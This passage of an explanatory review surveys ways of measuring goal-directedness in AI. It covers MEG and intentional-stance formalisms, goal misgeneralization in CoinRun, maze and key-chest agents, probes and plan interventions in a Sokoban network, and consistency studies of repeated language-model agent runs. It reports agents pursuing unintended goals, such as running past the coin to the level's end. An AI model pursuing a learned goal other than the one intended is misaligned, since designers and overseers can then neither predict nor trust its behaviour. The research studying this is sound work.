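Researchers also cannot use the score to tell a means from an end. Suppose the cyclist rides to the station solely to catch a train, and her route affects her chances of catching it only by getting her to the station. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in cases like this, her MEG for being at the station is at least as high as her MEG for catching the train. This is useful because evidence of a distant goal should already be visible in the steps towards it. But to find out what the cyclist wants for its own sake, a researcher needs another test, such as cancelling the train.

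In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argued that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their examples change the mouse's surroundings. In one, there is no cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

MEG gives a score of zero in both cases, because nothing the mouse does affects the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard replied that zero is also the highest score available when there is no cheese, so the mouse is technically as goal-directed as it could be. This objection seems to expect too much of the score. The mouse ends up in the black hole whatever it does, so arriving there is no evidence either way. The missing cheese is a more serious problem, because a hungry mouse might search an empty grid thoroughly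 and a score based on obtaining cheese would not reflect that search.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or any food, or it might only want to stop another mouse from having it. If a goal is a list of conditions, we can always add one more, and the old and new goals may predict the same behaviour in every situation observed so far. In CliffWorld, for example, the best policy for a four-square goal looked like the pursuit of a smaller one, and its behaviour could not show whether the other squares were part of the goal.

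An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by creating a situation in which they would lead to different actions, such as offering the mouse a choice between cheese and nuts, but no series of experiments can separate them all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts this and argues that a formal measure still addresses the worry about interpretation, because it makes explicit which candidate goals are being compared. Two researchers with the same list of goals and the same data would get the same result, but their agreement wouldn't show that the list was right.

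Rajcic and Søgaard raised a further problem for cases with two mice. If each mouse chooses its move by guessing what the other will do, neither has a fixed environment, and the calculation has to include each mouse's guesses about the other's guesses. The methods for handling this quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows.

They were also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system, as Xu and Rivera's classifiers do. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether another program could tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. Their explanation was that many different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. But the numbers determine everything a network does, so they must have contained the information, and running the network on examples of both tasks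 would have revealed it. The experiment shows that this method of reading the numbers failed, but it does not show that there was no goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard accepted that such measures can be useful in suitable settings, and recommended studying agents in realistic simulations instead of relying on a score.

### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) raise a more general challenge in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist tries to explain this behaviour by proposing an environment the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The explanation is acceptable if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because the system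 might have false beliefs.

Every system provably has at least one acceptable goal explanation, although it may be trivial. For instance, if success is impossible, everything the system does is equally good. A stricter requirement is that the explanation make the observed behaviour the only best choice, but any system that behaves without randomness has an explanation that meets it. The theorist can say that the system believes any other behaviour would make success impossible. On this account, the clockwork toy, with its cards in a fixed order, believes that any departure from the order would make it fail.

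A goal can never fully explain random behaviour, unless the system faces limits such as a lack of memory. A random policy is a mixture of fixed policies, and if the mixture is optimal, each fixed policy in it must be just as good. The goal of reaching (4,4) therefore explains why the woman always arrives there, but not why she chooses evenly among the 70 routes, since always taking the same one would serve her equally well.

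McGregor and colleagues called their result a kind of "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, and cited *Agents and Devices* as one such attempt. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether such features can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents.

The theorem is a problem for anyone who thinks that finding a suitable goal is enough to show that a system is pursuing it. It is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues, who fixed the environment, allowed only four goals and compared them with other explanations. The goal "It must do exactly what it does" is at least as complicated as a list of what the system does, so it would have no advantage over a device description once complexity is penalised. McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework cannot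 rank explanations and that the trivial ones would rarely be useful. The disagreement is therefore about the starting weights given to the explanations. With sensible weights, the comparison can still favour a goal, but the observer chooses the weights and the behaviour alone cannot justify them.

Even a good explanation can attribute surprising beliefs to a system. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it moves to a place where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it moves to a place where only action B can bring a first. It can't tell which place it is in. It needs only one success, so it should always choose B, because A can only bring a second. An observer who didn't know that one success was enough might conclude that the system believed it was probably in the second place, although it was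 nine times as likely to be in the first.

Looking inside the system can narrow the choice of explanation. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposed matching each of a machine's internal states with a set of beliefs about its surroundings. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new beliefs must follow from the old ones and the input by Bayes' rule, though they can still be wrong about the world. The machine's actions must also be the best ones for its goal, given those beliefs. This is stricter than fitting the machine's outward behaviour, but it assumes that the observer knows how the machine works inside and that the machine updates its beliefs without error.

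### Predicting what happens in new conditions

A goal explanation would be especially valuable if it could predict what a system will do in untested conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far this is possible for an AI system that always makes the best choice according to its own picture of the world. They assumed that this picture is accurate for the conditions in which the system trained.

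Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the training patients had. Two pictures of the world both fit the training data perfectly but disagree about these new patients:

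| | A works for | B works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions, either picture | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first picture | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second picture | 80% | 40% | A |

An example with 100 training patients shows why. Forty of them already had the new blood pressure, and B would work for all 40 and A for 20. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond if their blood pressure changed, so B could work for between 40 and 100 patients in total, and A for between 20 and 80. As far as the AI can tell, B could be up to 80 percentage points better than A or up to 40 points worse, so an observer who knows the AI's goal and has complete data on its training still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

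Better data can remove the doubt. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients already had the new blood pressure, and B worked for all 90 of them and A for 45. Then in the new conditions A could work for at most 55 patients and B would work for at least 90, so the AI would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a choice like this, and showed that watching the system in several different environments narrows the possibilities further. This is a strong reason to perturb a system in many ways instead of recording it many times in the same conditions. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how it changed, the observer can't rule out any choice.

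The prediction becomes weaker if the AI is pursuing something slightly different from what its designers measured. Suppose the AI has its own standard for a healthy patient, and at least 90% of the patients classified as healthy by the hospital's test also meet that standard. By the AI's standard, B could then be anything from 64 points worse to 82 points better than A. If the observer doesn't know how the two standards are related, the training data don't constrain the AI's preference.

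The forum post *grokking the intentional stance* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose we credit a system with a goal only if the goal also predicts its behaviour in new situations. To find such a goal, we would need assumptions about how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce, and the intentional stance doesn't supply them.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions needed to identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone. The agent must see everything relevant and always act in the best way for its goal, including in new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. The paper considers these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents, so it also looks inside the model for information related to its goal.

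## Experiments on agents trained by reinforcement learning

A trained network is in many ways easier to test than a pitcher or a bacterium, because researchers know which reward shaped it, can rebuild its surroundings at will, and can read and change every number inside it. MacDermott and colleagues constructed the CliffWorld policies they scored, so they knew what each one was doing. But a trained network learns its policy in training, so what it pursues is an open question even when the reward is known.

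### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 program-generated levels. The terrain varied between levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall.

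The trained agent could cross unfamiliar terrain and reliably reach the coin. The coin, the end wall and the right-hand edge of the level were all in the same place, so the agent's runs converged on all three. When the researchers moved the coin to random spots that the agent could reach, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and jumping over obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what it was trained for. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

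More training runs could not have exposed the problem, because the coin was always at the end of the level, so a policy heading for the coin and a policy heading for the end would behave the same way. A single level with the coin halfway along gives more evidence about which goal the policy is pursuing than all 100,000 training levels.

Moving the coin did not show whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply heading right, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

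| | Agent that wants the coin | Agent that wants the wall | Agent that heads right | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| Permeable end wall | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through the wall |

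The training method produces a network with an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and it hardly changed when a coin was in view. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have come to a different conclusion, that the goal was to reach the wall.

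The agent may reach the end of the level just because running right leads there, without pursuing the end as a goal. A level that can be finished only by first running left would be a stricter test. Another of the team's experiments comes closer to this. They trained a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The mouse still went to the corner. The way through a maze often leads away from the corner first, so a simple rule of moving up and right would not have been enough.

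### Other goals that coincide in training

In a second set of mazes, the mouse learned to find a yellow line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape, and the agent learned to favour colour.

A goal can also begin as a means to something else. In a game with keys and chests, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of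 keys that showed what it was already carrying. MEG cannot distinguish a means from an end, but changing the ratio of chests to keys revealed the difference here.

A little variety in training can prevent the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety an agent needs depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in the maze at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

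A baseline can also change how a result looks. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time. Without that comparison, the agent's score might suggest that it wanted the coin and often failed. The gap is too large to be luck, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava. They also found the agent jumping against the end wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

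Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agent hit the coin slightly more often than this, even when it had never seen one away from the end wall. The coin may therefore have had a small influence on the agent's route.

Armstrong and colleagues then tested ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. ACE compared images from the new levels, where the agent received no reward, with images from training, and proposed two possible goals, which matched reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person could then choose between them by looking at one image for each. After 100,000 further steps of training towards the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, though practice on the new levels may explain some of the improvement. A method that proposes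 candidate goals is useful, but the researchers already knew about both of these, so the experiment doesn't show that ACE would find one that nobody expected.

### Recognising pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that has learned the wrong goal and an agent that has merely broken down both earn little reward. To distinguish them formally, Langosco and colleagues used the calculation from *Agents and Devices*. They tried it on a 20-by-20 grid, with paths that they generated to imitate different kinds of policy:

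| What the path imitates | Surprise as an agent (nats) | Surprise as a device (nats) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the goal in its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
| Going to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wandering at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |

The calculation showed that the second policy was pursuing a goal, even though it was going to the wrong place. This worked because the list of possible goals included every accessible square. Nobody has such a list for CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

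### Sorting policies by the reward behind them

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure how goal-directed a policy is without naming its goal. Their method begins by producing policies in three ways:

1. Choose an action at random for each state.
2. Give every state, or every move between states, a random reward, then find a policy that is best or nearly best for those rewards.
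3. Do the same, but give almost no reward except in a limited number of places. This is a *sparse* reward, whereas the second kind is *dense*.

The third step addresses the problem that every policy is best for some trivial goal. Far fewer policies are best when only a few places offer a reward, and an agent usually has to look several steps ahead to reach those places.

Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to tell two of these kinds of policy apart. If it sees equal numbers of both kinds and gives a policy a probability *p* of belonging to the more goal-directed kind, the policy's score is:

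G = *p*/(1 − *p*)

A policy with a *p* of 0.9 scores 9, because it is nine times as likely to come from the more goal-directed method as from the other.

The researchers began with 10,000 tiny worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. Each world allows about a million policies. Some classifiers received the policy itself and a map of the world. Others received hand-picked features, such as how soon the policy starts looping, how many states it could reach from the ones it visits, and whether it gets stuck in one state. Getting stuck was the most useful clue, because random policies did it more often than the best ones. Combining the features improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points.

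The classifiers were much less successful at telling sparse rewards from dense ones. They also performed poorly in less orderly worlds. In one such test, 10,000 random reward functions produced almost 10,000 different optimal policies, so there were few recurring patterns for a classifier to recognise.

Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a simple game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. They trained 50 policies on dense rewards and 50 on sparse rewards, which were given in only 1% of states. The classifiers' inputs were the action a policy chose in each state and how the states were connected. The successful classifiers reached a test loss below 0.2, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 82%. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69. But for further tests, the researchers accepted any classifier with a loss below 0.6, which corresponds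 to a probability of only 55%.

Those tests raise doubts about what the classifiers had learned. Xu and Rivera took policies that played Taxi well and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' scores stayed about the same. The scores still didn't change when they swapped every action for its opposite, so that the taxi went north instead of south and tried to drop passengers off instead of picking them up. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to something like how often the taxi stayed in one place.

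*measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, an earlier forum post about the project, gave a more optimistic account and reported that the scores matched intuition. But it noted that an agent's score began to fall after about 10,000 rounds of training, and there is no obvious reason why more training would make a competent taxi-driving agent less goal-directed.

Sparse reward is a questionable stand-in for having a goal, because sparsity describes what the trainer did. An agent could earn a sparse reward by memorising one route, and an agent that cares about hundreds of small things could still pursue them with great persistence. Xu and Rivera recognised part of this problem, which is that researchers who assume a certain kind of training makes policies goal-directed have assumed what they wanted to test. There was also no independent standard to check the scores against.

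The stand-in is even weaker in their experiment on a language model. They fine-tuned one version on mathematics problems with feedback on all of the text, and another with feedback on a single randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word). A classifier reading the models' internal activity recognised the one with full feedback more than 70% of the time on a different set of problems. This suggests that the amount of feedback a model receives affects its internal activity, but it is little evidence of whether either model had a goal.

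### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

As the *Portia* spiders show, an animal can make a successful detour without planning it. Researchers can look for the plan inside a network. Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible to finish.

The network they studied is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in rules of the game or method for searching ahead. Its memory is arranged in a grid that matches the board, and it updates this memory several times before each move. Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels if they made it wait before its first move. This is indirect evidence of planning, since extra time wouldn't help an agent that had memorised a response to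 each position.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used *linear probes* to look for a plan inside an agent that plays Sokoban. These probes are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which side. Other researchers have since probed a language-model agent in a grid world.

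The probes did much better than probes given only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. While the agent played, they changed its memory so that the squares on the short route read "never", and the start of the long route carried an arrow. For comparison, they made random changes of about the same size. The alteration counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route:

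| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, altered plan | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, altered plan | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is a new version of James's test. The researchers changed the agent's plan instead of blocking its way, and the agent usually reached the same outcome by a different path. However, the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, all made for this experiment.

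In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a similar alteration on difficult levels not designed for the experiment. Their probe predicted at least 90% of the pushes 50 steps before they happened. Changing the plan for a box changed its direction as intended 49% of the time. This rose to 82% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box. Changing the agent's own planned steps worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count, which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

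When the researchers stopped interfering, the agent usually abandoned the inferior plan, formed a better one and followed it. The agent was compensating for a disturbance inside itself, which is hard to explain if it was following a memorised route.

They also found an explanation for behaviour that looked aimless. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost a tenth of a point with every step. Its plan tended to be worse than usual when it began a circle and to improve faster than usual while it walked. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to have been gaining time to plan. The circles would have lowered its score on a measure such as persistence, which counts moves towards the goal.

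### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues said that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans was mostly examples. Taufeeque and colleagues doubted, with low confidence, that the network compares several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, because they could not find such a value inside it.

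Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly resolved this disagreement by working out much of the mechanism. They found that the network stores each direction of movement in its own layers of the memory grid, which they called *path channels*. A high number on a square means that a box there will go in that channel's direction. The plan develops as follows:

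1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and turns when it can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

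The network therefore compares routes, but not by calculating how much reward each would bring. In one level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the connections through which one plan suppresses the other, and both plans stayed active.

The team also erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing an equal number of path channels still reduced success by 41.3%. The team found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they had trained separately.

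### Planning and habit

These experiments are strong evidence that the Sokoban agent plans. The network assembles a route for a board it has never seen, discards parts that don't work, and changes its behaviour when someone edits the route, whereas a habit would link a familiar situation directly to a response. The ability also developed gradually. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and the copies with more readable plans also gained more from extra time to think. Researchers could use such copies to test whether an agent's end states become more similar as it learns, and whether its paths do too.

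Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also found that the strength of a route in the path channels doesn't depend on its length. The agent generally takes the shorter of two routes because that route usually connects a box to a target first, and the researchers exploited this to get it to take the longer one. The agent's usual preference for the shorter route could easily be mistaken for an attempt to save steps, especially as its reward penalises every step.

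Finding a plan also doesn't show what goal the plan serves. In Sokoban, the target squares were always where boxes earned points, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level. A plan to put boxes on squares that look like targets would therefore look the same as a plan to earn the reward. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without a plan. The CoinRun network had no memory from one moment to the next, so it could not have carried a plan forward as the Sokoban network does.

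By the standard of Dickinson's test for rats, the Sokoban agent puts boxes on targets out of habit, even though it plans how to get them there. The trained network receives the board as input but not the reward, so it would keep pushing boxes onto targets even if doing so no longer brought any reward, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

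## Repeated runs of language-model agents on the same task

The Sokoban experiments relied on reading and changing a network's memory. Outside researchers can't do that with most commercial language models, but they can give an agent the same task many times and compare the outcomes with the steps that led to them.

Suppose the task is to refund a cancelled flight. In one run, the agent looks up the customer, then the booking, then the airline's rules, and issues the refund. In another, it starts with the rules, and in a third, it wrongly refuses the refund. The researcher resets the database before each run so that they all start from the same conditions. The outcome is usually whether the run passes the task's final check, and the path is the list of tool calls.

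The runs differ because of chance. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token. Runs can differ even at zero, because the load on a server affects the order of its arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny difference can decide between two almost equally probable tokens. One different word may lead the agent to run a different search and get different results. This kind of variation is weak evidence of a goal unless the agent has to correct for it.

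### Scoring endings and routes

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used this design to test how reliable agents are, not whether they have goals. They ran each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on every task, setting the temperature to zero wherever they could. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

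Their score for endings is:

Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeeded at a task. With five runs, the possible scores for one task are:

| Successes out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

A success rate of 0.5, which is possible only with an even number of runs, scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. The score depends only on whether each run succeeded, so an agent that refunds the same wrong customer five times scores the same as one that fails in five unrelated ways.

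With only five runs, luck can also raise the score. An agent whose success depended on a fair coin toss would average 0.2, because the tosses sometimes agree by chance.

For routes, there are two scores. Both compare every pair of runs of the same task:

Distribution score = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

Sequence score = 1 − average (edit distance ÷ length of the longer run)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each kind of action occurs in two runs. We average the two runs' proportions, calculate the entropy of the result, and subtract the mean entropy of the two runs. The divergence is 0 bits if the proportions are the same and 1 bit if the runs have no kind of action in common. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of actions into the other. For example, one run might look up the customer, the booking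 and the rules and then issue a refund, while another takes the same four actions but looks up the booking before the customer. The proportions are the same, so the divergence is 0 and the distribution score is 1. The edit distance is 2 and each run has four actions, so the sequence score is 0.5.

These scores can miss the detail that decides the outcome. A run that refunds $40 and a run that refunds $400 have the same distribution of actions, but only one may be correct. Because a list of actions leaves out part of the path, such as the refund amount, the outcome can be less predictable than the list.

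Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for all the models. An agent that could do a task often failed to do it again. For example, if each run has an 80% chance of success, at least one of five runs will almost certainly succeed, but all five will succeed only 33% of the time. The distribution scores were much higher than the sequence scores, so agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.

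Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. If only their routes varied, they would be doing what James admired in Romeo, reaching the same end by different paths. But the overall consistency score averages scores for outcomes, routes and resources such as time and money, so an agent that always reached the same outcome would still lose points for varying its route. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that varied routes can be useful, since an agent that explores several may cope better with obstacles. A researcher looking for goals therefore has to consider the outcome and route scores separately.

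### Tools that fail

The same team also introduced errors in the agents' tool calls, logins and connections to other software with a probability of 0.2. They then divided the success rate with errors by the success rate without them and capped the ratio at 1. Most models scored close to 1.

This resembles closing a street on the cyclist's way to the station, so it is better evidence than repeating the task unchanged. However, an agent can get past many of these faults by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail less than 1% of the time. An agent following the fixed rule "if you see an error, repeat the call" would therefore do well even if nothing in it depended on the outcome. A permanent fault would be a harder test, because the agent would have to find another tool.

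The score also compares total success rates, so an agent that succeeds at 60% of the tasks with faults and 60% without them gets a perfect score, even if it succeeds at different tasks in each condition.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five versions of each task's instructions, all with the same meaning, and some models succeeded considerably less often. They found it counterintuitive that agents could handle technical failures but not a change of phrasing. An agent tracking only the outcome the customer wanted should do equally well whether the customer asks to "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

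### The same tools with different details

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) distinguished which tools agents chose from how they used them. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulated, such as an inbox and a calendar, and always gave the same response to the same input. The models ran at a temperature of 1, which made their choice of words more random than in most of the tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

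Yagubyan's *tool sequence similarity* applies the sequence score's formula to the names of the tools. *Argument consistency* compares the details, or arguments, that the agent gives each tool. It divides the number of details that two calls share by the number of distinct details in the two calls together. For example, two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text share two of four distinct details (the recipient, the subject and the two texts), so they score 0.5.

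On average, tool sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69:

| Type of task | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding information | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The ambiguous requests included "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", which doesn't specify an outcome. The agents' final messages to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even when the tool calls matched.

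The agent's runs were correct 90.2% of the time on tasks where the tool sequences were very similar (a score of at least 0.90), and 61.2% of the time on tasks where they were less similar. Argument consistency had no statistically significant relationship with correctness. Many of the differences in arguments were trivial, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" in an address book that ignores capitals.

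Runs that reached the same outcome therefore differed in their details but not in the tools they used. Similarly, if a neighbour records a cyclist's position to the nearest centimetre, she never takes the same path twice, but if he records only the streets, she may take the same path every day. When an agent varied its tools, it was less likely to reach the right outcome.

Part of this result comes from how Yagubyan defined correctness. A run could be correct only if it used every tool on a required list, so leaving one out made the run incorrect and usually lowered its similarity score too. Many of the tasks also had only one sensible route, which would make the sequences similar anyway. To send Alice a message, for example, the agent has to find her address before it can send the email.

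The evidence also doesn't establish that varied arguments are harmless. Argument consistency had a correlation of 0.12 with correctness, compared with 0.32 for tool-sequence consistency. But the reported significance levels imply only about 75 data points for each correlation, too few to rule out that the two relationships are equally strong.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between tool sequences began in the first two steps, and recommended monitoring those steps to catch unreliable runs. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge. In longer customer-service tasks, an agent's first action is usually a message to the customer, and agreement between runs on that action is a weak predictor of whether a run will succeed.

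### Different routes to an equivalent outcome

Two runs that achieved the same thing can look different when compared by the tools they called. Bouchard and Chauhan tried comparing outcomes directly in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (August 2026). They gave a second language model the transcripts of two runs and asked whether both had reached the same result. The runs could ask different questions, call tools in a different order or retry failed steps and still count as equivalent. The second model did not see the hidden grading instructions or the grade. The *trajectory equivalence rate* is the share of repeated runs that the second model considers equivalent to a reference run.

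This is close to what a test for goal pursuit needs, because it allows the route to vary and compares the endings in more detail than success or failure does. Bouchard and Chauhan checked the model's judgments against the contents of the database after retail and airline tasks. They counted two runs as equivalent if both left the database in the correct state, and as not equivalent if only one did. Over 1,365 pairs, 88% of those the model called equivalent were equivalent by this standard, and the model recognised 93% of the equivalent pairs. The standard doesn't cover pairs in which both runs failed, which would matter most in a search for an unintended goal.

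Bouchard and Chauhan tried to predict success, on the theory that an agent whose runs agree is probably right. They had five models each do one reference run and three repeats of tasks from four collections, three of them from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. They reported the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, outcome equivalence scored 0.87 on the airline tasks, while comparing the order of actions scored 0.63. Apparently, its runs reached equivalent outcomes by different routes often enough to make route comparisons misleading. But there were only 50 airline tasks, and the model failed 13 of them. Across all models and collections, outcome equivalence averaged 0.69 and the best action-based score averaged 0.71, though the latter had the advantage of being the best of four in each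 case.

Outcome equivalence did worst when the agent usually failed. On telecom tasks, GPT-4o mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and the score fell to 0.34, which is worse than guessing. Most comparisons there were between two failed runs, and an agent that always fails the same way looks as consistent as one that always succeeds.

### Predicting the ending from the route

In *Divergent Paths* (October 2026), Gill, Gogia and Guzmán found that early differences between agents' runs are often good predictors of how each run ends. If agents corrected for those differences, we could learn little from them about the outcome. The researchers ran three models 50 times on each task and converted every action, and every response from the tools or the user, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained simple classifiers on about 33 runs of a task and used them to predict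 the outcomes of the rest. On the measure used by Bouchard and Chauhan, the best classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of task.

The order of events usually added little to the predictions. One type of classifier counted how often each group of similar steps occurred. When it could also use sequences of up to five steps, its predictions got worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and task collection. This fits the finding that agents choose similar actions in a varying order. Much of the variation in order seems not to affect the outcome, whereas differences in the actions or in the responses to them do.

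The last few steps of a run may show that the agent has issued the refund, which can make success easy to predict from the whole run. Gill and colleagues therefore trained another program to predict the outcome while a run was still in progress. It compared the unfinished run with completed successes and failures of the same task, and made a prediction only when it was at least 90% confident. On τ²-bench, it made a prediction before the end in 45% of runs, and 84% of those predictions were right. On a collection of tasks that test the use of software functions, it made early predictions in 37% of runs, and 90% of them were right. On simulated medical cases, early predictions were little better than chance.

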